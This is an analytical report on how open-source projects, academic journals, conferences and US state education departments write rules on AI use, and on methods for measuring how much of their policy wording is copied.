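Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share. Most popular projects keep their code in a public repository on the website GitHub. An outsider proposes a change there by opening a "pull request", and the project's maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide whether to accept it. A maintainer who accepts bad code may have to repair it for years.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli classified 281 AI policies from these projects by hand for *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, published in September 2026. They found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, about one in eight, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 30 policies separately and agreed on 90 per cent of the labels.

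Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Permission usually has conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code, and 48.8 per cent require disclosure. Some projects want contributors to name the tool and others want them to state the extent of its use, either in the pull request, in the commit message, or in both.

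The smaller study from May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), covered 1,000 repositories and 118 policies, of which 78 per cent allowed AI and 22 per cent discouraged it. Hora and colleagues see no sign in the two studies that projects are becoming stricter. That is fair, but the rise from 78 to 83.3 per cent is not good evidence that projects are becoming more permissive either. The second sample includes less popular repositories, and the category "discourage" in May became "forbid" in September, so some policies may have changed category even though their text stayed the same.

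The share of projects that ban AI also depends heavily on who compiled the list. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) combines the May data with a volunteer's list of 106 projects, 36 per cent of which ban AI. A curator interested in the debate is likely to collect projects that took a stand. We can learn little from either list about the seven in eight popular repositories where Hora and colleagues found no policy.

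To see how the rules change, Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026, and had revised 51 per cent at least once by the time of the study. Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear explanation. Eight of these tightened quality controls, with notes such as "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work", and seven improved the disclosure rules. Five only made the policy easier to find. Most of the others enforced human accountability, restricted AI use or extended the policy to new activities such as reviewing. At least one project loosened its policy, replacing its ban on AI-written pull requests with instructions for coding agents. Judging by the notes, maintainers seem to have been reacting to what contributors had sent in, though they may be more likely to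 explain a change if something had annoyed them.

### What open-source projects borrowed

Hora and colleagues did not examine whether projects copied one another, but the policies that they and Hora and Robbes quote share whole sentences.

| Projects | Words in both policies | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty and RustPython | "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed" | RustPython names other tools as examples and adds where to disclose |
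| uv and rust-analyzer | "Due to the foundational nature of our projects" | uv's developers "support" using AI, rust-analyzer's "allow" it |
| attrs and Requests | "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw" | Requests adds a permanent ban for accounts that behave like bots |
| Spec Kit and Agent Skills | "We welcome and encourage the use of AI tools to help improve" | The project's name and the last item in a list |
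| OpenClaw and Plate | "AI PRs are first-class citizens here" | Plate adds instructions for AI agents |

The phrase "our projects" fits uv's policy well because the company behind uv makes several tools. It is odder in the policy of rust-analyzer, which is a single tool, so rust-analyzer's maintainers probably copied it from uv's policy.

The paired projects also have similar outlooks. OpenClaw is itself an AI agent, and Plate's maintainers welcome code that AI wrote with little human help, while the maintainers of attrs and Requests, both Python libraries, are much warier of such code. Maintainers seem to choose a position first and then look for a project that has already expressed it well. This kind of copying spreads sentences without making projects agree, which is why the same study found identical wording but no common standard for disclosure.

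*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) provides more evidence that maintainers read one another's rules. The researchers searched 800 popular repositories and found 37 projects with AI rules. They then followed links in the discussions and changes that had introduced those rules, and found 30 more cases, including other projects' policies and guidance from foundations that support several projects. This method is good at finding connections but cannot show how common they are, because a project that wrote its rule alone would have left no link to follow. A link does not prove influence either, since a maintainer may cite a policy in order to reject it.

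These policies do not appear to come from journals. The clearest sign is that open-source projects have never agreed on the rule, adopted by nearly every journal, that AI cannot be an author. Programmers can credit a co-author with a line at the end of the message that describes a change, and some coding agents add themselves there automatically. The maintainers of Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, accept such a line as a way to disclose AI use. The maintainers of Requests tell contributors to delete it, and those of RustPython want a line reading "Assisted-by" instead. Kafka's maintainers treat the line as a record of where code came from, so they can accept a machine in it without treating the machine as responsible.

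Many open-source projects hold contributors responsible in another way, by requiring them to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. Fifteen of the 42 projects with bans in Robles and German's sample gave such certification as a reason, because a contributor cannot honestly certify code whose origin nobody can trace. This is close to the journals' argument that an author must be able to answer for the work, but the certificate existed before ChatGPT, so maintainers did not need to get the argument from journals.

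### Why the rules differ

Maintainers who ban AI mostly complain about the work of checking submissions. Of the 42 projects, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 code quality, 24 copyright and 8 ethical objections to the AI industry. FastAPI's maintainers call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". Contributors used to have to spend time on a change before anyone else did, which discouraged careless ones and gave maintainers a sign that the rest were serious.

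If the effort of checking contributions drives the rules, they should be strictest where checking is hardest. The best test is to compare rules within a single project, where the same maintainers made them and their general attitude to AI cannot explain the difference. Robles and German found that NumPy, SciPy, Matplotlib and several others permit AI-written code if contributors disclose it, but prohibit AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can run tests on code, but a report of a bug that does not exist looks like a real one until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it.

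This also helps to explain why Wikipedia forbids AI-generated contributions that most open-source projects would allow. No program can reliably test whether a sentence in an encyclopedia matches its source, so a volunteer has to read both. Stack Overflow's policy is harder to explain this way, because readers can often test an answer by running its code, although a wrong answer is already public by the time they do.

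| Institution | Who checks, and when | Who makes the rule | Main rule on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Volunteers and readers, after posting | Moderators, within limits set by the company | No AI-written answers |
| arXiv | Moderators, briefly, before posting | arXiv itself | Authors may use AI and answer for everything |
| English Wikipedia | Volunteer editors, after publication | Editors, in open discussion | No AI-written article text, apart from copyedits and translations |
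| Open-source project | Maintainers, before they accept a change | The same maintainers | Usually allowed if the contributor understands the code |

Some projects restrict AI for reasons other than saving reviewers' time. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, ban all AI contributions partly because they review a newcomer's first patch to help develop a future colleague, and the review teaches nobody if a model wrote the patch. Other projects ban AI only in conversation. Of the policies in the September study, 27.8 per cent forbid AI in conversation and 13.9 per cent permit it. Some of these bans save time, but others reflect a wish to deal with people. The maintainers of Nix, a tool for installing software, write that "human communication must remain human".

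In most of these projects, the people who check contributions also write the rules. At journals, by contrast, editors set policy for reviewers who mostly have no vote on it. Five open-source projects in Robles and German's sample, including Ghostty, let trusted maintainers use AI freely while restricting outsiders. This is defensible, since the maintainers know one another's work, but it means that a strict policy may be a poor guide to how the project's own code is written. There is more conflict where the people who set policy are not the ones who do the work. Stack Overflow's moderators, for example, went on strike against the company. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, halted a trial of AI-written article summaries after editors called it a "ghastly idea".

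The Wikimedia Foundation, the closest thing Wikipedia has to an umbrella body, has an AI strategy that is friendlier to the technology than the German and English editions' bans. It could not make the editions follow that strategy because volunteers decide what goes into articles. Open-source foundations have little more control over their projects. The Linux Foundation has published advice on disclosing AI use and tracing where code comes from, but Robles and German found that projects still set their own terms. RustPython's maintainers require contributors to name the model they used, while the Linux kernel's maintainers recently dropped that requirement to avoid "free advertising to proprietary software companies".

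## Policy audits: how alike the rules are

Researchers audit policies to find out how common a rule is among thousands of journals, which a few dozen documents cannot show. They pick a set of journals, often the highest-ranked in one field, and read each journal's instructions to authors. They answer the same questions about every journal, such as whether it bars AI authors and whether authors must disclose their use of AI, and count the answers. In most audits, two people code at least some of the journals separately to check how often they disagree.

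The largest audit, He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), covered 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their subject category in a citation ranking. It tested whether AI policies slow the spread of AI writing and found no sign that they do. He and Bu collected the policies in January 2025 and had an OpenAI model sort them into four categories. A Google model checked the sorting, and people settled disagreements between the two models.

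| Rule on authors' use of AI in writing | Journals, January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, with compulsory disclosure | 3,556 | 69.5% |
| No rule found | 1,529 | 29.9% |
| Prohibited | 27 | 0.5% |
| Allowed, without compulsory disclosure | 2 | 0.04% |

Of the 3,585 journals with a rule, 99.2 per cent require disclosure. Most of the other 29 prohibit AI, and only two allow it without requiring disclosure. One, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, does not ask for disclosure because its office cannot screen papers for AI consistently. The other, a journal of environmental economics, holds authors responsible for any errors that AI introduces and lets them decide whether to mention using AI.

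He and Bu collected the policies again in October 2025 and found that almost 800 more journals required disclosure, which would bring the total to about 85 per cent. Most of the additional journals had no rule in January. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the researchers searched by hand the first time and then used an automated crawler, which may have found pages they had missed.

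The definitions also affect the counts. He and Bu studied rules about writing, so a journal that had rules only for reviewers or images went into the "no rule" category. They also told the model to treat a ban on AI authors as background, so a journal whose whole AI policy was the authorship rule could have ended up there too. Their study therefore does not show that 30 per cent of leading journals had no AI policy at all. The count of 27 bans is uncertain as well. It includes the *Annals of Mathematics*, which refuses papers "generated using AI products", but that wording does not clearly rule out using a chatbot to fix the grammar.

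### What nearly all journals agree on

The first audits date from a few months after ChatGPT's release. *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers* (Bhavsar, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lund and Naheem examined 300 top journals in late spring 2023 and found AI policies at 176. Almost 99 per cent of these policies barred AI from authorship, and 3.4 per cent banned AI altogether. Later that year, Ganjavi and colleagues found guidance at 87 of 100 highly ranked journals but at only 24 of the top 100 publishers.

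Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, found policies at 91 per cent of the journals in their sample and contrasted this with the 24 per cent figure, which they mistook for a share of journals. The comparable figure is 87 per cent. This suggests that most prominent journals had an AI policy by the end of 2023, and that later growth came mainly from less prominent ones. *Editors' role in shaping the publishing environment and guiding authors* reports a similar pattern among 168 general medical journals. By a rough count, 85 per cent of those in the top quarter by citations offered guidance on AI, compared with 79 per cent in the second quarter and 70 per cent in the third.

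Bhavsar and colleagues audited the 162 members of STM, the publishers' trade association, at the end of 2023 and found that only 56 (35 per cent) had an AI policy for authors. However, the members include organisations with little reason to have one, such as Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The researchers also counted publishers that left the matter to their journals as having no policy. But they counted a position paper from the Federation of European Publishers, a lobby group, as one of the 56 policies.

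Four later audits each covered a branch of medicine. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came from the same research group at Oklahoma State University, and each coded 100 journals. *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing* (Giusti, Filetti and colleagues, 2026) coded 60 cancer journals. Kelly and colleagues coded 25 orthopaedic journals and seven general medical ones.

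| Audit | When | Sample | Has an AI policy | Of these, bar AI authors | Of these, require disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhavsar and colleagues | Late 2023 | 162 STM members | 35% | 91% | 82% |
| He and Bu | January 2025 | 5,114 journals | 70% | Not counted | 99% |
| Giusti and colleagues | Early 2025 | 60 oncology journals | At least 97% | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| Kirby and colleagues | November 2024 to July 2025 | 100 neurology journals | 97% | 100% | 99% |
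| Chen and colleagues | November 2024 to July 2025 | 100 endocrinology journals | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Kelly and colleagues | March to April 2026 | 32 journals, mostly orthopaedic | 91% | 76% | 97% |

The journals and publishers that do not bar AI authors do not address the subject. None of the five teams that looked for a policy allowing AI authors found one. At least one exception exists outside their samples. He and Bu mention a 2025 Stanford conference, the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, that required an AI as first author. Its organisers wanted to see what AI could do as a scientist, so a rule that protects the ordinary meaning of a byline did not suit their purpose.

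Institutions may agree on the authorship rule because they all reasoned from accountability. The disclosure rule does not follow from accountability, yet by mid-2023 COPE, WAME and ICMJE had all told authors to disclose AI use, and several large publishers had made disclosure compulsory.

Journals agree much less on what authors should disclose and where. Of the 29 journals with policies in Kelly and colleagues' sample, 11 want the statement in the methods section and four in a section of its own. The others ask for it in the cover letter or in several places, or do not specify a place. He and Bu's category covers both a journal that wants one sentence in the acknowledgements and a journal that supplies a template for listing every passage of AI text, so the 99 per cent figure measures only agreement that authors should disclose something.

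### Images, generated text and sanctions

The neurology and endocrinology teams asked the same questions about AI help with writing, AI-generated content and AI-generated images. The table gives the number of journals, out of 100 in each field.

| Use of AI | Neurology: allow / prohibit / not stated | Endocrinology: allow / prohibit / not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 93 / 0 / 7 | 64 / 1 / 35 |
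| Generated content | 77 / 16 / 7 | 22 / 38 / 40 |
| Generated images | 37 / 39 / 24 | 50 / 5 / 45 |

Taken at face value, the audits suggest that endocrinology journals are far more relaxed than neurology journals about AI images and far stricter about AI text. It is hard to think of a reason for this difference. The journals also come largely from the same companies, with Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley publishing 47 of the neurology journals and 59 of the endocrinology ones.

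The coding probably accounts for much of the difference. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (Chigwada and Ngulube, 2026) states that Springer Nature prohibits AI-generated images. Springer Nature publishes 23 of the endocrinology journals, but the coders recorded a ban on AI images at only five endocrinology journals in total. They must therefore have recorded at least 18 of the Springer Nature journals as allowing AI images or having no stated rule. Perhaps they did not follow a link to the publisher's policy, or they treated an exception to the ban as permission. A different pair of people coded the neurology journals and may have made different choices.

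The audit of STM members has a similar problem. Bhavsar and colleagues counted 20 publishers that allow AI images and 42 that allow AI to help draft sections such as the introduction. *Policies on Artificial Intelligence Among Academic Publishers*, a conference abstract by Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues about the same audit, gives 14 and 33. Both versions report 56 publishers with policies, none of which allows AI authors. The counts differ only where the policies need interpretation.

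The usual checks on coding would not reveal differences in how audits define their categories. Kelly and colleagues had a second person code ten of their 32 journals and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. That very good score shows only that two people using the same definitions gave largely the same answers. Another team might define "generated content" differently and also score 0.90.

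Some of the disagreement is real, since publishers reach different conclusions from the same premise. Chigwada and Ngulube compared the policies of Emerald, Frontiers, Sage, and Taylor & Francis in late 2025. All four bar AI authors and hold people responsible for the work. Emerald also forbids authors to generate an abstract or literature review with AI, which it says would violate its authorship criteria, but Taylor & Francis welcomes AI as a source of ideas and as help for authors who are not native English speakers. The *Journal of Numerical Mathematics*, whose ban is one of He and Bu's 27, goes further than Emerald. It refuses AI-generated papers primarily because AI tools cannot take responsibility for them, an argument most editors use only against listing chatbots as authors.

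Many policies have no rule on smaller questions such as proofreading. Of the 56 policies Bhavsar and colleagues reviewed, 14 allow authors to proofread with a chatbot, four forbid it and 38 don't mention it. When a policy doesn't mention it, an author cannot tell whether a grammar check needs to be disclosed. Explicit exemptions can also be unclear. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford quotes a critic who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends.

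Sanctions are the least common element. Giusti and colleagues found that only 21 of the 60 oncology journals state what happens to an author who breaks the AI rules, such as rejection or retraction. These included 8 of 20 journals at Springer Nature, 3 of 17 at Elsevier and 4 of 6 at the American Association for Cancer Research, but none of the 6 at Wiley. They also reported a statistically significant difference between publishers (p = 0.048), but this is weak evidence because some groups are very small, and one has only a single journal.

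Chinese journals may do better on penalties but have the same trouble with disclosure. In *中国科技期刊使用人工智能政策的研究及对策建议*, 李, 苏 and colleagues sampled 200 leading Chinese scientific journals and analysed the AI policy texts of 40. They found graded penalties for authors but no consensus on what a disclosure should contain, where it should go or what template to use. In *Assessment of the implementability of generative AI disclosure governance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored Chinese journals' policies on how much openness they demand and how well equipped the journals are to carry them out. At 62 per cent of the journals, the score for demands was higher than the score for capacity.

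### Rules for reviewers

Audits of author policies usually leave out the rules for reviewers, so Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected reviewer policies from 111 leading venues in May 2026. They sorted the venues, 63 conferences on AI and language technology and 48 medical journals, into four groups.

| Reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
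|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| The venue itself uses AI to help review | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

The partial policies also differ. Conferences mainly let reviewers use AI to polish their language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals with partial policies forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript.

Fichtl and colleagues attribute the contrast to medicine's better-developed publication ethics, and above all to ICMJE, whose recommendations most medical journals follow. This explains well why all but one of the medical journals have taken a position, but less well why most of them chose a ban. ICMJE tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that cannot assure confidentiality, so a journal that simply adopted its text would be in the "partly allowed" group. ICMJE's own members also have different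 rules. *The Lancet* and JAMA prohibit reviewers from using AI, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* allows it with disclosure. Medical editors may be stricter for other reasons, such as the harm a bad clinical paper can do, and AI conference organisers may be more lenient because their reviewers build these systems and use them every day.

The medical pattern seems to have been stable for two years. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals* reports that 78 of the 100 journals had guidance for reviewers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 46 (59 per cent) prohibited AI, and 71 prohibited uploading any manuscript content. The samples differ, so the match with Fichtl and colleagues' 58 per cent is partly luck. Still, the figures show no sign of the loosening that took place at the German and Australian research funders in 2026. Journals in the humanities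 and social sciences are less likely than those in science and medicine to have any guidelines for reviewers, according to Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review*, which cites a 2026 study by Wang and Gong.

### Computer science conferences and Chinese journals

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, many of which belong to a society such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). These societies have AI policies but do not always impose them on their conferences, so the conferences show what happens when a parent organisation imposes its policy less strictly than a commercial publisher does.

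Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope*, followed 64 leading conferences over two successive years. The number with an AI policy rose from 18 to 32. By the second year, 12 of the 13 AI conferences had rules for authors, compared with 10 of the 29 on computer systems and none of the seven on theory. Fewer conferences had rules for reviewers, three in the first year and 11 in the second.

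Three of the researchers also rated each policy from 1 (almost all AI use restricted) to 5 (almost anything allowed, with no reporting). The average for authors rose only slightly, from 3.50 to 3.61, while the average for reviewers fell from 3.00 to 2.18. Most conferences that newly adopted reviewer rules chose strict ones. Ratings for author policies covered the whole scale. CVPR, an IEEE-affiliated computer vision conference, scored 5, and UIST, an ACM conference on user interfaces, scored 1, although both societies' own policies scored 4.

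Eleven of the 31 author policies in the second year were the society's own, and all of these scored 4. Seven of the 13 conferences that added an author policy between the two years adopted the society's text, so more than half the growth came from a few decisions that ACM or IEEE had already made. But the 20 conferences that wrote their own rules reached quite different conclusions, even though their organisers work in the same discipline and face the same authors. Nahar and colleagues also noticed that many other conferences do not mention their society's policy and may not know that it exists.

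Chinese journals are useful for the opposite reason, because many of them are outside the large Western publishers. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* ("Several journals issue rules on AI use"), a news report by 岳 (2026), describes rules that appeared in July and August 2026. *Vocational and Technical Education* refuses to list AI as an author because an author must be a natural person who can take responsibility. *Consumer Economics* requires authors to do the core work themselves, including the research design, argument and conclusions, but allows AI for tasks such as finding literature and polishing language if they disclose it. Its reviewers may not upload manuscripts to public AI platforms or let AI do the reviewing.

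An author in London or Boston would find all this familiar, but the rules for editors less so. *Consumer Economics* tells its editors to rely on their own judgement, not on AI, when they check a manuscript's academic quality, ethics and political orientation. Editors in China have political duties that editors elsewhere do not, and the journal has applied one of these existing duties to AI, much as NIH applied its confidentiality rules to chatbots.

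### How many decisions the counts represent

Auditors usually count journals as separate cases, but journals with the same publisher often have the same policy. According to Yan and colleagues, the editors observed that what appears to be a journal's policy may come from a publisher or a society.

Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped cases like these. They use it in surveys that sample several people from each household. The design effect is

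1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the average number of journals per publisher. The other term, r, measures how much more alike two journals from the same publisher are than two journals from different publishers. It is 0 if the publisher makes no difference and 1 if all of a publisher's journals have the same rule. Dividing the number of journals by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

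Kelly and colleagues sampled 32 journals from 12 publishers, so m is 32/12, or 2.67. If every publisher had one rule for all its journals, r would be 1 and the design effect would be 2.67. The audit would then have 32/2.67, or 12, independent cases, and a margin of error around any of its percentages would be about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated from 32 cases.

Kelly and colleagues are unusual in reporting how consistent journal policies were within each publisher. Five of the 12 publishers in the sample had more than one journal. All nine Elsevier journals showed the same policy, as did both SAGE journals and both Springer Nature journals. The eight Wolters Kluwer journals, which have no central policy, ranged from a strict policy to none. Wiley has a central policy, but one of its four journals showed no sign of it.

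The true value of r is therefore below 1. At the other extreme, if the 12 Wolters Kluwer and Wiley journals each decided alone, they made 12 decisions. Adding one each for Elsevier, SAGE and Springer Nature and seven for the single journals gives 22, which corresponds to an r of about 0.27. So the 32 journals represent between 12 and 22 decisions.

Even this is generous, because the formula with a plain average assumes that publishers are about the same size. Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer together have 17 of the 32 journals, so any percentage of journals depends mainly on these two companies. The usual adjustment replaces m with an average that gives larger publishers more weight. This average is the sum of the squares of the publishers' journal counts divided by the total number of journals, which is 176/32, or 5.5.

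| r | Independent cases, plain average (m = 2.67) | Independent cases, weighted average (m = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |

The value of r also depends on the question. Three of the 32 journals had no AI policy, and they came from three different publishers, so knowing a journal's publisher barely helps to predict whether it has one. The publisher counts imply an r of only about 0.08, though three journals are too few for a reliable estimate. For the content of a policy, r is much closer to 1 at companies like Elsevier. An auditor's figure for how many journals have a policy is therefore much more reliable than the figures for what the policies contain, but judging agreement depends on the figures for content.

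The same correction slightly weakens the contrast between medical journals and AI conferences. Of the 28 medical journals that forbid reviewers to use AI, seven are *Lancet* titles, five are JAMA titles and three belong to the JACC family of cardiology journals. Five of the journals that partly allow it are *Nature Reviews* titles, all with the same rule. If we count each of these four families once, the 48 journals become 32, of which 16 forbid AI. The share that forbid it falls from 58 to 50 per cent, still well above the conferences' 21 per cent.

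We cannot repeat this for the 5,114 journals in the largest audit without knowing who owns each one and which have their own rules. But a handful of companies publish a large share of the world's leading journals, and Lund and Naheem found in 2023 that most policies came from the publisher. The 3,556 disclosure rules therefore probably come from far fewer decisions, perhaps a few hundred. Only those decisions can count as separate judgements in favour of the rule, and some of them may have followed COPE or one another.

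### What a snapshot leaves out

An audit records what was on a website when it was checked. He and Bu acknowledge that they do not know when each journal adopted its policy. Their January and October collections show that disclosure rules increased during 2025, but not which journals adopted them first or whether later adopters had any connection with those journals. Thirty journals that adopted a rule on the same day on their publisher's instructions would look the same in these data as thirty that adopted it one at a time after watching their rivals.

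Researchers could use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to find when each journal's AI policy first appeared, at least where it saved copies often enough. Chen and colleagues used it to check whether any journal had changed its instructions while they were collecting data. Sometimes the current page leaves little doubt about where a policy came from. Kelly and colleagues found an orthopaedic journal that had moved to a new publisher but still displayed its old publisher's AI policy, which conflicted with the new publisher's rules.

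The reasons for a rule are harder to find than the rule itself, because most instructions to authors give at most a sentence of justification. The auditors could only note whether a journal cites an outside authority. Of the 100 neurology journals, 26 cite COPE on AI, 14 cite ICMJE and 10 cite WAME. In endocrinology the figures are 12, 9 and none. These bodies may have had more influence than the citations suggest, because a journal that links to its publisher's policy has no need to mention COPE, even if the publisher based that policy on COPE's statement.

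## Wording and citations: how much was copied

An audit can show that two journals both require disclosure, but not whether one took the rule from the other. To find out, researchers compare the policies' wording and citations. Every available method misses some copying, and most can also suggest copying where there was none.

### Three ways to measure copying

The simplest method is to search for identical runs of words. A program takes every sequence of ten consecutive words in one document and checks whether it also appears in another. The sequences overlap, so a copied passage of n words produces n − 9 matches, or 91 for a passage of 100 words.

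Long matches are hard to explain without copying or a shared source, but short ones are often just the usual way of naming something. The Council of Science Editors (CSE) authorship rule covers "Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools (such as ChatGPT or chatbots)". If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the first eight of those words also appear in a row in COPE's statement, but either organization could have written them without copying. Researchers therefore set a minimum length, and ten words is long enough to exclude most stock phrases.

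Requiring a match of at least ten words also makes copying easy to miss. Changing one word in the middle of a copied text breaks all ten of the ten-word sequences that contain it, so changing every tenth word would leave no matches while keeping 90 per cent of the text. Translating a policy has the same effect.

Sentence similarity scores can catch some reworded copying. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score treats two lists A and B as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, (A · B) / (|A| |B|). It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences are unrelated. Paraphrases score highly, but so do two editors' separate statements that a chatbot cannot be an author, because they mean the same thing.

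Unlike either of these methods, citations can in principle show who copied whom. Researchers draw a network with documents as points and citations as arrows, which shows who relied on whom. The network misses unacknowledged copying and includes citations made only out of courtesy.

Published accounts can also get the order of adoption wrong. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025), a study of how authors use AI tools, states that ICMJE, JAMA and WAME quickly endorsed COPE's position, but COPE was joining WAME and JAMA. A network of who followed whom, if built from such accounts, would have some arrows reversed.

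### COPE's statement in other people's policies

COPE's statement is 166 words long, so it has 157 ten-word sequences and 162 five-word sequences. The table compares it with four pages that name COPE as their authority. The counts ignore capitalization and punctuation.

| Page | Ten-word sequences shared | Five-word sequences shared | Longest shared run | Relation to COPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society | 157 | 162 | 166 words | Verbatim adoption |
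| Ukrainian journal | 148 | 158 | 120 words | Verbatim adoption |
| EDP Sciences | 7 | 27 | 16 words | Endorsement |
| Geological Society of America | 0 | 4 | 6 words | Adaptation |

AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* reprints the whole statement and states that the society's Committee on Publications has adopted it. The Ukrainian journal's *Generative AI Policy* also contains every word of the statement. Its score is lower only because the editors inserted a heading, "Use of AI by authors", which breaks the nine sequences that would have run across that point. Removing headings before comparing the texts would avoid this.

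The Ukrainian journal's page contains 94 per cent of the sequences in COPE's statement, but COPE's text makes up only about a third of the page. The rest covers matters that COPE's statement does not address. Reviewers may not put a manuscript into an external AI system but may use AI to improve the language of their reviews, and editors may use it for technical checks but not to decide what to publish. A percentage of shared text is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which document it is a percentage of.

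EDP Sciences, a French publisher, announced that, as a COPE member, it supports COPE's position and that its own stance may evolve. The announcement mostly summarises COPE's statement, but the summary ends with 16 consecutive words from it, on authors' liability for breaches of publication ethics. It also contains a nine-word match, "are fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", which a search for matches of at least ten words would miss.

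The Geological Society of America's *Authorship and Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* requires authors to follow COPE's guidelines and gives the same reasons as COPE, slightly reworded and in a different order. The longest run of words the two texts share is "assert the presence or absence of", which is shorter than the stock phrase in CSE's rule. Ranking policies by longest shared run would therefore put CSE closer to COPE than the Geological Society is, even though the Society openly relies on COPE.

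The Geological Society of America also changed the rule. COPE asks authors to disclose AI use in the methods section or a similar one. The society requires a separate section stating which parts of the paper came from AI, and a first-page footnote if any of the text did. It therefore thought more about disclosure than the mathematicians did, even though both cite COPE. If another journal also required a first-page footnote, that would be good evidence that its editors had read this policy.

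### When the wording and the citation disagree

The Colombian journal Revista Prospectiva says on its page *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* that its rule is "in accordance with COPE's position statement on AI tools". The page shares no ten-word sequence with that statement, but its wording matches that of the commercial publisher Wiley. Both policies say that AI tools "cannot be considered capable of initiating an original piece of research" without human direction, and that the tools cannot hold copyright or be accountable for a study's design.

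The Colombian editors seem to have used an older version of Wiley's policy. The *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) refer to "AI Technology", while the journal refers to "Artificial Intelligence Generated Content (AIGC) tools", a term that appears in Mayer's (2024) slides for a talk on Wiley's policies. Wiley's text also cites COPE, in the same place and in nearly the same words, so the journal probably copied the citation along with the rest. Counting citations would therefore credit COPE with a policy that the editors most likely took from Wiley.

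A journal in Kyiv has the opposite problem, because its page does not name its likely source. The three sentences of its *Policy on AI assisting tools* make the same three points in the same order as Springer Nature's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Springer Nature writes that language models do not "satisfy our authorship criteria", and the journal writes that they do not "meet our authorship requirements". "Accountability for the work" becomes "a responsibility for the paper". Both pages also include a provision for papers without a methods section. The longest run of words they share is seven, so a search for shared ten-word runs finds nothing. The wording is consistent with translation into Ukrainian and back into English, but a deliberate paraphrase would look much the same.

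These six pages show that some journals copy, but not how many. No study seems to have measured shared wording across journals on a large scale. He and Bu gathered the policies of 5,114 journals, which would supply most of the texts for such a study, but they sorted the rules into categories and did not compare the sentences. The study would have to account for journals that share a publisher, and it would need similarity scores as well as word sequences to catch cases like the one in Kyiv.

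### American school guidance

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest measurement of copying in AI guidance. It compares 1,539 pages of advice to schools, published by the education departments of 35 US states and Puerto Rico by the end of August 2026. Oregon published first, in August 2023. Each state runs its own schools and the advice is mostly non-binding, so the departments were free to write what they liked.

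The documents Memon and colleagues compared share a great deal of text, including 6,239 ten-word sequences and 88 pairs of nearly identical sentences (a similarity score of at least 0.98). Much of it comes from a template by TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes an AI toolkit for schools. Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

Only about 69 copied passages of 100 words would produce all 6,239 matches. If the total counts matches between every pair of documents, far fewer passages would be enough, because a passage shared by four documents is counted six times. Some matches may also come from states quoting the same federal law. The count still shows that states reused whole passages, because a page identical to TeachAI's would not be written by chance.

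Memon and colleagues also traced 5,351 references to 328 sources. Only five sources appear in at least half of the documents: two federal laws on children's privacy, the US Department of Education, TeachAI, and ISTE, an association for educational technology. Two-thirds of the sources appear in just one state's document. For any two states, on average only 13% of the sources cited by either were cited by both. States in the same region did not share more sources than states far apart, which counts against neighbours copying one another.

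The most cited non-profits are TeachAI, which appears in 28 documents, and Code.org and Digital Promise, which appear in 16 each. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI, and all three wrote the toolkit together, so a state that cites all three may be relying on one group of people.

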